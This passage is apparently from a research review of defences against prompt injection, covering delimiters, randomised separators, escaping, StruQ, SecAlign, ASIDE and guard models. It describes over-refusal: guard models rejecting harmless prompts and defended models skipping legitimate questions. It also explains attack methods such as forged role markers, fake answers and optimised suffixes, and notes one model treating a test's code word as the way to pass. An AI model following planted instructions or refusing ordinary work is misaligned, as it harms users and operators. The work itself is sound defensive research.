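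Repeating the instruction works best against a request to abandon the task, because the second copy contradicts that request. It is less effective against a request to do something extra. If the operator asks twice for a two-sentence summary of Maria's email, a model can write the summary and then follow a request to suggest a restaurant without breaking either copy of the instruction. To prevent that, the operator has to add a prohibition, which turns the repeated instruction into a warning.

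Shi and colleagues tested such a warning. Placed after the invitation, it stopped far more attacks than Spotlighting did. It also did far better than a description of prompt injection, with examples, placed before the invitation. They attribute this gap mainly to position, which is plausible, but the two texts also differed in content. The warning told the model not to reveal private information, which the attack was trying to obtain. A fair test of position would use the same text in both places.

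Shi and colleagues point out that the specific wording also has a drawback. A user may want the model to send private details to someone they trust, and a blanket warning could prevent that.

### Delimiters and reminders in agents

An agent may read dozens of files and command outputs during one task, so a single pair of tags or one final reminder is not enough. *INFUSE* compares two defences that repeat their cues at every step. The first, which it calls delimiter isolation, puts each piece of outside text between markers that name its source, such as a file, then adds a sentence telling the model not to obey instructions from untrusted data.

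The second, instructional hardening, marks the trusted text instead. The software puts the user's task in square brackets and tells the model to follow only the bracketed instruction. After each new piece of outside text, it repeats that rule and tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text above.

The table gives average attack success rates for five models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The third defence has the model rewrite outside text as neutral information before the agent reads it.

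| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Rewriting outside text | 41.9% |
| Delimiter isolation | 25.7% |
| Instructional hardening | 14.3% |

Delimiter isolation helped all five models. Rewriting was less reliable and made attacks slightly more successful on GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-14B, perhaps because the same model had to remove the injected instruction and might follow it instead.

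*INFUSE* describes delimiter isolation as purely structural, but the wrapper it uses includes a warning. Instructional hardening also combines brackets with a rule, so the 11-point gap between the two defences doesn't show that instructions work better than delimiters. The gap could come from marking the trusted text, stating the rule at the start, or the wording of the reminder.

The benefits may be somewhat larger than they appear in the table. For three of the models, the undefended average covers up to ten tasks, while the tests of these defences cover only seven. The three missing tasks had lower attack success rates across the whole benchmark (15% to 26%) than the other seven (30% to 52%), so they probably lower the undefended average. However, the researchers chose all ten because agents were especially vulnerable on them. Across the full benchmark, undefended attacks succeeded only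 19.6% of the time, so defences could lower that rate by much less.

The effect on ordinary work varied widely. With instructional hardening, the share of tasks completed under attack rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 8.6 points for GPT-4o mini, but fell by 16.9 points for Gemma-3-12B. Delimiter isolation lowered the share by 18.3 points for Gemma-3-12B and 3.6 points for GPT-4o mini. An operator would need to test a defence on the model that will use it, as SEP's results for Gemma-2B also suggest.

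### Text that imitates a delimiter

The main objection to delimiters is that an attacker can write them too. If the operator marks the end of an email with a closing tag, the sender can put the same tag in the middle of the message and follow it with an instruction. The email then appears to end early, and the instruction appears to come from the operator. Hines and colleagues raise this objection and advise against plain delimiters because of it, even though delimiters halved the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

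Prompt injection has been compared to the abuse of early telephone networks, which sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. Hobbyists learned to play the tones and made long-distance calls for free. Telephone companies solved this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Language models have no separate channel, although developers can reserve certain tokens for the application's use.

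Operators who have to use ordinary text as a delimiter can keep it secret, change it at random, or alter any copy of it in the incoming data. Secrecy is the weakest of these defences. Hines and colleagues tell defenders to assume that attackers have seen the whole system prompt, and a model may also reveal a delimiter when asked. In *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026), one attack asked Llama-3.3-70B to repeat the markers around its input, and the model did so in all 30 runs with each of two kinds of separator.

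A random delimiter is a stronger defence because the attacker has to guess it. If the application builds the delimiter from *k* characters, each chosen from *N* symbols, there are *N*ᵏ possible delimiters. Five characters drawn from ten symbols give 100,000. If the application draws a new delimiter for each request, learning one doesn't help the attacker guess the next.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, in which the application picks from a fixed list of *n* separators. They assume that an attacker who knows the list and guesses correctly always succeeds. If attacks with a wrong guess succeed at an average rate *p*, the total risk is

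1/*n* + *p*(*n* − 1)/*n*.

With 100 separators and a *p* of 5%, this gives 5.95%. A longer list can remove almost all of the first term, but the risk never falls below *p*. Randomizing the separator protects against imitation, but it doesn't stop a model from following instructions in the email even when the boundary is clear. Those failures account for most of the risk in this example.

### A new separator for each request

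Attackers can also read a fixed list of separators if it is public, as Wang and colleagues' list of 84 is. Dorzhiev and Liu replaced the fixed list with separators that the application generates for each request. Each contains the word BEGIN or END and 24 unpredictable characters, taken from a cryptographic hash of the time, a session number and a random value. They compared the two methods using the same explanatory sentence, so only the separators differed.

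| Model and attack | Runs per method | Separator from the fixed list | New separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, disguised spelling with a claim of urgency | 100 | 88% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, manipulation of the context | 100 | 9% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, instruction split into pieces | 30 | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, disguised spelling with a claim of urgency | 100 | 45% | 38% |

The new separators clearly helped Llama-3.3-70B. The difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is small enough to be due to chance. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest that a more vulnerable model has more to gain, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

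Unpredictability probably doesn't explain the improvement on Llama. The attack with disguised spelling used the same text in every run and no separator leaked, so it couldn't have copied the current separator under either method. The new separators may instead have been easier for the model to recognise, because they all have the same long shape, with an explicit label between rows of equals signs, while those in the fixed list vary in style. A test with one fixed separator in the new style would show whether randomness added anything.

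Randomness had a more direct benefit in the tests where Dorzhiev and Liu measured leaks. An attack that inserted fake boundary markers got the model to reveal its real separator in 47% of runs with the fixed list and in none with new separators. The attack never changed the summary under either method, so new separators help by denying the attacker a separator to reuse later.

The first row also shows that a low average attack success rate does not rule out an attack that usually works. Wang and colleagues had reported an average of 8.2% for the same Llama model with separators from the same research, but an attack they had not tried succeeded 88% of the time.

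### What escaping protects

Escaping addresses imitation delimiters by changing the data itself. Before inserting the email into the prompt, the application substitutes a harmless code for any character that could form a delimiter. Web developers have long done this to stop visitors from inserting working HTML into a page, and developers now also use some of the same tools to build prompts.

Rashidi (2026) tested one of these tools in *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*. Handlebars is a template language in which a developer writes fixed text with slots for data. By default it escapes data for HTML, but the developer can choose to insert the data raw. HTML escaping changes angle brackets but not square brackets, colons or hash signs, so it should break a forged tag in angle brackets but have no effect on a forged Markdown heading.

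Rashidi first checked which role markers survive escaping, which doesn't require running a model. He then built 16 scenarios in which the untrusted text was written to look like a new message from a more trusted role, with an instruction for the model to abandon its task. The table gives the results for GPT-4o mini.

| Markers that the attacker forged | Types that survive escaping | Success with raw data | Success with escaped data |
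|---|---|---|---|
| None, only the instruction | – | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | 2 of 2 | 88% | 88% |
| "Human" and "Assistant" with colons | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 format | 2 of 6 | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML, an OpenAI format | 0 of 2 | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 format | 0 of 3 | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style role tags | 0 of 4 | 94% | 75% |

This experiment isolates the effect of escaping well, because the operator's tags and wording stay the same within each row. Attacks succeeded less often only where escaping had damaged the forged markers. Each percentage comes from 16 scenarios, each run three times, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the pattern matches what we would expect from checking which markers survived escaping.

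In the first row, an instruction with no forged markers succeeded about 90% of the time, and escaping can't help against it. The other rows don't show which formats are safer, because the operator's part of the prompt also changed to match each format.

The choice of model mattered more than escaping. Averaged over all seven rows, escaping lowered the attack's success rate from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini, from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 96% to 94% on GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the attacker's instruction, with or without escaping. When the attacker instead asked for a secret in the system prompt, escaping made no statistically significant difference on any model.

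In these tests, the forged markers reached the model as ordinary text inside the user's message. Some software converts such text into real control tokens, and Rashidi expects raw data to be more dangerous there. He advises escaping the delimiters that the prompt uses. HTML escaping gives some protection if an operator encloses Maria's email in angle-bracket tags, but an operator who introduces it with a Markdown heading needs a rule that also changes hash signs.

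Even a correct escaping rule depends on the model reading the altered characters as plain text. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that imitation still works against current models, sometimes even after escaping. Their attacks forged trusted data, such as the sender of an email, instead of instructions.

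## Delimiters and roles learned in training

How a model treats a tag around an email depends on what it has learned about such tags, and ordinary training seldom teaches it to ignore requests inside them. A developer who can change the model's weights can teach this directly, by training it on thousands of prompts to ignore instructions planted in the data. The delimiter before the data then affects the model's behaviour even if the prompt doesn't explain it. The risk is that the model learns a simpler rule than the developer intended.

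### StruQ: reserved tokens, a filter and misplaced instructions

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) presents a trained defence with three parts. The application passes the instruction and the data separately to a small program, the front end, which joins them into one prompt. The front end marks each part of the prompt with reserved tokens, new vocabulary entries that serve no other purpose. These replace the hash signs, the colon and the words "instruction", "input" and "response" from an older plain-text format. If an email contains those words, the model receives them as ordinary tokens.

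An attacker could still type a string that the tokeniser converts into a reserved token. The second part, a filter, deletes those strings from the data, along with any double hash sign. It repeats until a pass changes nothing, because deleting one string can join the text on either side into another.

The third part is fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues took a public dataset of instructions and answers and changed half of the examples that included data. In some, they added an instruction from another example to the end of the data. In the others, they put a fake answer and imitation delimiters before the added instruction, so that the original task seemed to have finished and a new one begun. The target was always the answer to the original instruction. Maria's email, for example, might end with a question about dinosaurs, and the target would still be a summary.

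The planted instructions come from the same collection as the genuine ones, so the model cannot tell them apart by their wording and has to use their position in the prompt. Yi and colleagues had earlier trained a model on separately written attacks. Chen and colleagues suspect that such training can teach a model to reject instructions because of their style instead of their position.

The table shows attack success rates before and after StruQ. The attacks told the model to print a fixed word.

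| Attack | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 6% → 0% | 5% → 0% |
| Instruction with an override phrase | 12% → 0% | 11% → 0% |
| Fake answer with the real delimiters | 96% → 0% | 96% → 0% |
| Text that another model rewrote repeatedly | 97% → 9% | 100% → 36% |
| Suffix found with the model's own gradients (GCG) | 97% → 58% | 99% → 56% |

StruQ had little effect on utility, which Chen and colleagues measured as the share of answers that a judge model preferred to those of a reference model. This win rate rose from 67.2% to 67.6% for Llama and fell from 80.0% to 78.7% for Mistral. Without training, putting quotation marks around the data lowered the success rate of the fake-answer attack on Llama only from 96% to 85%.

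With the filter and training in place, using reserved tokens instead of the old plain text did not lower the success rate of the strongest attack using real or similar delimiters, which was 1% in both cases. Reserved tokens had a slightly higher win rate, at 67.6% against 66.0%. Imitation delimiters with a typo, a missing colon or capital letters worked at least 61% of the time on undefended models and at most 1% of the time on models defended with StruQ.

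Chen and colleagues also tried teaching the model to trust only the correct delimiters by training it to reject prompts with the wrong ones. Without the filter, the best attack succeeded 70% of the time on this model, compared with 41% on the undefended model, and this model also rejected some harmless prompts. Training on examples of misplaced instructions worked much better than training on examples of incorrect delimiters.

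### SecAlign: an answer to prefer and an answer to avoid

StruQ trains the model only on the correct answer. A language model can produce a vast number of answers, so making one more likely may do little to make a particular bad one less likely. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as StruQ, therefore trains the model on both the correct answer and a bad one.

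Each example has a prompt *x* with an instruction planted in its data, a preferred answer *y*ᵂ to the genuine instruction, and a rejected answer *y*ᴸ to the planted one. For Maria's email, *y*ᵂ would be the summary and *y*ᴸ the answer about dinosaurs. The existing dataset already has an answer to every instruction, so nobody has to write or rate new ones. Training minimises

−log σ( β log [π(*y*ᵂ|*x*) / π₀(*y*ᵂ|*x*)] − β log [π(*y*ᴸ|*x*) / π₀(*y*ᴸ|*x*)] ).

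Here π is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy made before this training. Each ratio measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. The function σ turns the difference between the two terms into a number between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls their scale. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

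Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the preferred answer's probability stays the same and the rejected answer's log-probability falls by 20, the difference becomes 2 and the loss drops to about 0.13. In tests on Llama-7B, StruQ brought the average log-probability of rejected answers down to about −140 and SecAlign to about −300.

The strongest optimised attack succeeded on Llama-3-8B-Instruct 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. The figures for Mistral-7B-Instruct were 89%, 27% and 1%. Manually written attacks never succeeded against SecAlign, which did not lower either model's win rate.

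Chen and colleagues tested whether a model trained to ignore instructions in data also struggles to process text that contains them. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with and without SecAlign training, to rewrite sentences that were themselves commands. In 50 cases that they read by hand, the undefended model treated the command as text to rewrite 16% of the time, and the SecAlign model did so 52% of the time. A mail assistant needs this ability to report a request in an email without acting on it.

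### Meta-SecAlign and the last instruction

SecAlign's training examples always had the planted instruction at the end of the data, so models trained on them learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it came from the user. This was a problem for agents, where the system message usually contains instructions and the user's request comes after it. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that SecAlign reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed from 59.8% to 6.2%. In one example, a user asked the model to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and it returned an empty reply.

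Meta-SecAlign makes two changes. It plants about half of the instructions at the beginning of the data, and it trains on the undefended model's own answers. The table shows how these changes affected Llama-3.3-70B on AgentDojo.

| Source of training answers | Planted instructions | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 59.8% | 14.7% |
| The model itself | End only | 15.5% | 0% |
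| The model itself | Beginning or end | 84.5% | 1.9% |
| An older OpenAI model | Beginning or end | 15.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Beginning or end | 57.7% | 7.7% |

Varying the position raised utility by 69 points, but when the answers came from the older model, utility was still 15.5% (fourth row). The position shortcut therefore explains only part of SecAlign's failure. The 0% attack success rates are also weak evidence of security, because those two models followed few instructions of any kind.

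Utility rose above that of the undefended model only on this Llama model. On Qwen3.6-27B, released in 2026, Meta-SecAlign lowered attack success on AgentDojo from 26.7% to 2.2% and utility from 89.7% to 87.6%. Chen and colleagues also planted two to ten instructions throughout news articles, in positions not used in training. Attack success fell from 52.9% to 0.0% on Llama-3.3-70B, so the model had learned more than to ignore instructions at the two ends of the text. GCG still succeeded against it 47.1% of the time after Meta-SecAlign.

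### Training on a ranking of roles

StruQ and SecAlign distinguish only trusted instructions from untrusted data. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues trained models on an instruction hierarchy. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the models learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones and to ignore those that conflicted. The model therefore has to judge whether two instructions conflict, which StruQ's training examples never require.

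Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge* why it is hard to train models to prioritise higher-ranked instructions. A model can fail because it can't follow the higher-ranked instruction at all, some conflicts are subtle, and models can learn to refuse too often as a shortcut. The team's dataset, from OpenAI, contains tasks whose answers a program can check, and they also generated new attacks against the current model during training. Training this way raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1% and reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6% to 0.7%, with minimal loss of capability.

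Commercial models still follow harmless embedded instructions far more often than harmful ones. In the Meta-SecAlign paper's tests, which placed attacks in tool results, AgentDojo attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time on GPT-5 and 2.3% on Gemini 3 Pro. With SEP's harmless questions, the rates were 52.6% and 74.6%, compared with 4.0% for Llama-3.3-70B trained with Meta-SecAlign. The companies don't disclose all their defences, so these figures don't isolate the effect of hierarchy training, but they suggest that the commercial models rely partly on recognising harmful requests.

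### Five embeddings before the prompt

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and train only a few tokens added to the prompt. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, put five new tokens before the whole input. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers called an embedding. They start with random embeddings for the new tokens and adjust only those numbers, about 20,000 in total, using StruQ's objective and mixture of examples.

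DefensiveTokens work like a warning that can't be written in words. For Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute values in an ordinary token's embedding add up to 34 on average, compared with 4,332 for a DefensiveToken. An application can leave the tokens out when it handles only trusted text, and the model then behaves exactly as before. The tokens don't mark where the data begins, so the application still needs the chat template's delimiters.

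Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the tokens lowered the average attack success rate from 27% to 0.24% on TaskTracker, a test with 31,000 cases, and from 26.6% to 5.2% on InjecAgent. GCG attacks still succeeded 48.8% of the time, down from 95.2%. The average win rate hardly changed.

Utility depended heavily on the position of the tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, five tokens at the start lowered the win rate only slightly, from 29.1% to 28.5%. Five tokens trained for the end of the input stopped every attack in the same test but cut the win rate to 5.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens at the start work better because they can influence how the model processes everything that follows.

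### ASIDE: a different representation for data

The word "suggest" normally has the same embedding in an operator's instruction as in an email supplied as data, so the model has to work out from context which one it is reading. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) marks the difference directly by changing the embedding of every data token.

The application labels each piece of text as instruction or data. For data, the software takes the numbers in each embedding two at a time and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

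(*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, *x*₄, …) → (−*x*₂, *x*₁, −*x*₄, *x*₃, …).

ASIDE rotates the embedding of each data token so that it is perpendicular to the original and has the same length. The rotation is fixed and adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to use it. An attacker who types a closing tag cannot undo the rotation, because the application rotates everything labelled as data. ASIDE gives no protection if the application mislabels the text.

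Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six models on ordinary instructions, with no planted attacks, and compared each model using ASIDE with the same model using special tokens and a prompt that explained them. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 points (Llama 2 7B) to 44.1 points (Mistral 7B). Utility was mostly similar, although Mistral answered fewer of SEP's questions when they appeared in its instructions.

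With ASIDE, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on Yi and colleagues' text tasks, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a set of attacks taken from StruQ. Some results got worse. For StruQ attacks placed somewhere other than the end of the data, success on Llama 2 7B rose from 45.3% to 50.2%. ASIDE makes the distinction between instructions and data easier to learn, but a model still needs examples that teach it what to do with instructions in data. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with training against attacks but did not test this.

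To test whether the rotation caused the improvement, the researchers gave the planted question ordinary instruction embeddings in a trained ASIDE model and left the rest of the data rotated. The model then answered the question almost twice as often, although the question's text and position were the same.

### Does the model learn the role, the token or the position?

SecAlign's failure on agents shows that a model can use position in place of role. The ASIDE test shows that a model can use a role label separately from position. Most chat models have no such label in their embeddings, so researchers have to examine the models' behaviour and internal activations to infer what the models learned.

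Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. They measured how often a model followed the system message's rule over the user's, then subtracted how often it followed the first rule when both were in the user's message. A positive difference means the system role gave a rule extra weight.

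The difference was +45 points for Gemma-4-31B, +20 for gpt-oss-20b and +19 for the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. It was close to zero for two other Gemma models, one of which has no separate system role. Qwen2.5-7B and two Llama models gave a rule less weight when it came from the system message, with differences of −15 to −29 points. All eight models followed the rules at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted, so the rules were not too difficult.

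The same study varied the wording of both the system's rule and the user's message. When the user's message used the style of a jailbreak, an attempt to talk a model out of its restrictions, the two Llama models followed the system's rule at most 2% of the time. Gemma-4-31B's compliance with the rule stayed high under every combination of wording. Tone can therefore override the system role in some models but not all, although a jailbreak usually changes the demand as well as the tone.

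Balp-Straffon and colleagues then examined the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the system's rule in only 10% of conflicts. A simple classifier used the activations just before the reply to predict which rule the model would follow, with 97% accuracy when both outcomes were weighted equally. A classifier given only the rules, their order and the style of wording reached 80%, so the activations contain information about the outcome beyond these features. This does not show that the model recognises which rule has authority.

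They also shifted the activations during generation along a direction averaged from four classifiers, which raised compliance with the system's rule from 13.2% to 53.0% on four pairs of rules. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%. A classifier can therefore detect a distinction accurately without identifying what controls the behaviour, which is also a reason for caution about Ye and colleagues' role classifier.

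Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, adjusted the values that attention passes from each instruction to the rest of the model. Their method amplifies the system's instruction and weakens the user's in the attention heads where the user's instruction has more influence than the system's on the first word of the reply. On the conflicts from *Control Illusion*, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's compliance with the system's rule from 4.9% to 92.0%, far above the rate achieved by telling the model to "always follow" that rule. The method strengthens whichever instruction the operator selects, and can also make a model favour an intern's rule over a chief executive's, so its success doesn't show that the model had learned to rank the system's instructions above the user's.

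These experiments concern conflicts between system and user messages, not instructions in tool results, which Dave Fisher tested in *Role Boundary Plasticity*, a 2026 forum post. He asked Claude Opus 5 about the weather and put an instruction in the tool result to ignore the question and print a code word. The model complied in none of six trials. When he sent the same text as a user message, it complied in all six, which is correct behaviour because users are entitled to change their request. Role clearly affected the response, but six trials are too few to establish how secure the model is. Even if it complied 39% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance of resisting six times in a row.

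Forged delimiters weakened this resistance. Opus 5 complied about 83% of the time when the tool result included an imitation of Llama 3's message header, and never when the same wording appeared without it. Claude presumably doesn't use Llama's format, so resemblance to a role marker was probably enough. Fisher also tested 16 models and found that they added the code word to their answer in 85 of 96 trials when the tool result asked them to, but replaced their whole answer with it in only 33 of 96 when asked to do that. This fits the earlier explanation that models react to instructions that openly conflict with their task.

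A model that learns one boundary between roles may not respect another. In Balp-Straffon and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b gave extra weight to the system role, but it followed instructions in tool results in 80 of Fisher's 90 trials. The code word that the instructions asked for may have inflated such figures because it looked like part of a test. Another model, in its written reasoning, treated printing the word as the way to pass.

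## Defences that react to surface cues

Some defences reject harmless text because it resembles an attack. The usual explanation is shortcut learning, in which a model does well in training by relying on a feature that only correlates with what its developer wanted it to learn. Suppose a developer trains a guard model on 10,000 emails, half of them attacks, and the word "ignore" appears in 95% of the attacks and 1% of the harmless emails. A model that rejects every email containing that word would miss 250 attacks and wrongly reject 50 harmless emails, an error rate of only 3%. But it would reject any harmless email that uses the word, such as one telling a colleague he can ignore last week's agenda.

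A delimiter or a position can serve as a shortcut in the same way. Test data from the same source as the training data won't expose the problem, because the shortcut works there too. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested defences on harmless prompts that share a feature with attacks. They report that defences react to position, certain trigger words and unfamiliar topics, with the strongest evidence for position.

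### Two questions in one prompt

Li and colleagues put two unrelated multiple-choice questions in one prompt and asked for both answers. They tested Llama-3 and Mistral models with no defence, with StruQ, or with SecAlign. The table shows how often each model gave no recognisable answer to MMLU questions.

| Model | Defence | No answer to first question | No answer to second question |
|---|---|---|---|
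| Llama-3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama-3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues call these refusals, but they counted every response from which they could not extract an answer. The models were probably skipping questions, since StruQ and SecAlign train a model to answer one instruction and leave another unanswered, not to refuse. The models could still answer correctly. Mistral with SecAlign was right on 37% of the second questions it answered and 31% of the first ones.

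The 90% figure for Llama-3 may reflect the role of the message containing the second question, rather than the question's position. In the prompt printed in the appendix, the first question is in the user's message and the second is in a separate message with the role "input", which Chen and colleagues use for untrusted data in Meta-SecAlign. The model left a question in data unanswered, which is roughly what the defence's developers trained it to do, but this was still a mistake because the system message asked for both answers. *ReasAlign* (2026) reports a similar failure, in which a user told Meta-SecAlign to follow the instructions in some submitted content and the model ignored both the real task and the planted one, since both were in the data. However, SecAlign's original template for Llama-3 put data in the user's message, so it is unclear which role the tested model had learned to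 treat as untrusted.

The Mistral results are better evidence. Both questions were in the same user message, nothing marked the second as data, and the prompt asked for both answers at its beginning and again at its end. The model still skipped the second question, and SecAlign's template for Mistral may be why. According to Chen and colleagues, that template separates instruction from data with only a space. A model can't learn to recognise data from a character that also separates ordinary words, and the planted instructions in training always came at the end, so position was one of the few useful cues left.

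The paper is inconsistent about whether the undefended models received two questions at once or one at a time. A longer test, with five questions in each of 173 prompts, removes that doubt for one pair of models. Undefended Mistral's response rate stayed stable across the five questions, while the StruQ version's dropped sharply from the second question onwards.

The claim about unfamiliar topics has much less support. Li and colleagues report that defended models lose accuracy on academic subjects missing from their training data, in what they describe as a single-question test. But five of the six averages they report are within 0.1 points of those from the two-question test, so most of the loss probably comes, again, from models skipping the second question.

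### Trusting whatever comes first

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, isolated the effect of position more cleanly. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to treat the system message as an instruction and the user's message as data. They used only harmless training examples, so the model could not succeed by memorising attacks.

The tuned model resisted many attacks, but when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, its answers hardly changed. It had learned to treat certain tasks, such as checking grammar, as instructions wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its success rate against one set of attempts to extract the system prompt from 33% to 96%.

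The improved model relied on a different shortcut, closeness to the start of the prompt. When the researchers put general instructions, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant, before the real task, its accuracy on a test attack fell from 100% to below 50%. It also failed when they changed only the numbers that encode each token's position and left the text the same, so distance from the start was enough to cause the failure. An operator could weaken such a defence by opening the system prompt with a few lines about the company.

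### Words that often appear in attacks

Li and colleagues compared false refusals on several thousand ordinary harmless prompts with those on 113 harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks ("trigger words"). To calculate the published gaps, they subtracted the undefended model's rate on the trigger-word prompts for trained defences, but the same guard model's rate on ordinary prompts for guard models. The table uses the second method throughout and adds a test in which they deleted the trigger words from the same prompts.

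| Model or guard model | Ordinary prompts | Trigger-word prompts | Change in points | Trigger words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no defence | 2.2% | 7.1% | +4.9 | – |
| Llama-3, StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% | +11.7 | – |
| Llama-3, SecAlign | 0.0% | 15.9% | +15.9 | – |
| Mistral, no defence | 0.9% | 2.7% | +1.8 | – |
| Mistral, StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% | +4.0 | – |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 0.1% | 0.0% | −0.1 | – |
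| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | +40.1 | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | +49.4 | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | +4.1 | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | +21.4 | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | +21.7 | 86.7% |

Only two guard models, ProtectAIv2 and LakeraGuard, had jumps of 40 to 50 points, and each prompt contained three trigger words. The paper wrongly attributes jumps of this size to a single trigger word and to both kinds of defence. The largest change for a trained defence was 15.9 points, compared with 4.9 points for undefended Llama-3 on the same prompts. Mistral with SecAlign showed no change.

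The figures for trained defences also come from an unusual task. Li and colleagues asked these models to judge whether each prompt was an injection and counted "yes" as a refusal. A model that misjudges Maria's email in this test might still summarise it correctly.

Deleting the words gives cleaner evidence because it compares versions of the same prompts. ProtectAIv2's rate fell by 30 points, about three-quarters of the gap between its two original rates. LakeraGuard's fell by only 11 of its 49 points, so something else about these prompts, perhaps their topics, must explain most of its false refusals. Deepset's guard model hardly reacted to the deletion and rejected most harmless prompts of either kind. Deletion can also leave a broken sentence, which may itself affect a guard model. The paper mentions control prompts that replace the trigger words with harmless technical terms but gives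 no figures for them.

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on examples modelled on the instruction hierarchy made it less sensitive to who lifted a restriction. Wang and colleagues tested the model with system messages that forbade certain requests, and added a sentence lifting the restriction to either the system message or the user's message. The model should follow that sentence in the system message, where the operator is entitled to change the rules, but disregard it in the user's message. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% when it was in the system message. After fine-tuning, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%.

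### NotInject and the cost of catching attacks

The 113 prompts with trigger words come from NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts that Li and Liu (2024) built in *InjecGuard* to measure false refusals. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless text, then kept those that ranked much higher in attacks. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers filtered the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote sentences with one, two or three of the words, and the researchers checked by hand that the sentences were harmless.

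The table shows how often guard models rejected these sentences and how many real attacks they caught in a separate test. GPT-4o acted as a guard model here. InjecGuard is Li and Liu's own model.

| Guard model | One trigger word | Two | Three | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 97.1% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 23.9% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.7% | 7.1% | 20.4% | 53.2% |
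| GPT-4o | 4.4% | 14.2% | 21.2% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 8.8% | 10.6% | 18.6% | 77.4% |
| LlamaGuard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% | 28.3% |

A high rejection rate on NotInject does not by itself prove that a guard model reacts to trigger words. PromptGuard also rejected 73% of ordinary harmless prompts, so it flagged most text. LlamaGuard 3 almost never rejected a harmless prompt, but it missed nearly three-quarters of the attacks.

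ProtectAIv2's rate more than doubled between one trigger word and two, which fits a trigger-word shortcut. The topics also changed, though. Everyday questions make up 58 of the 113 one-word prompts but only 19 of the three-word prompts, while technical questions become more common. LakeraGuard rejected 20.4% of the three-word prompts in 2024 and 58.5% in the later test by Li and colleagues. It is a commercial service, so its model or settings may have changed.

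Newer guard models do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Granite's rejection rate rose from 1.8% with one trigger word to 10.6% with three, and Qwen3Guard's from 0% to 3.5%. LLaDA-Guard rejected none of the prompts. But these guard models screen for unsafe content in general, so their low rates could have the same explanation as LlamaGuard 3's.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

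A guard model can also learn to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained attack classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 public datasets. Six contained only attacks and five contained only harmless text, so a classifier could label prompts from those eleven correctly just by recognising the dataset. The datasets were also easy to tell apart, since a separate classifier identified them with 96.6% accuracy.

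Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When he left each dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUC fell to 0.912.

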